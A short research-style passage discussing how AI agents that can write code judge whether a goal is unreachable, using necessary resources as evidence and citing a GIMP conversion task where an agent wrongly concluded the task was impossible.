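Unreachable goals are harder to recognise when an agent can write code. An agent with a fixed list of tools can check whether the list contains what a task requires. If it can also write programs or find other tools, a missing tool no longer shows that the task is impossible, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. The agent also cannot easily prove that no plan exists, because it has no complete list of operators for everything its programs might do.

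An agent can still look for something that every successful program would need, such as a particular file, device or account, and check whether it is available. This resembles explaining a failed plan by pointing to a waypoint that every plan would have to pass through. The check depends on the agent correctly judging what is necessary. In the GIMP task, the agent was right that the usual loader and both helper programs were missing, but wrong to conclude that the conversion was impossible without them.
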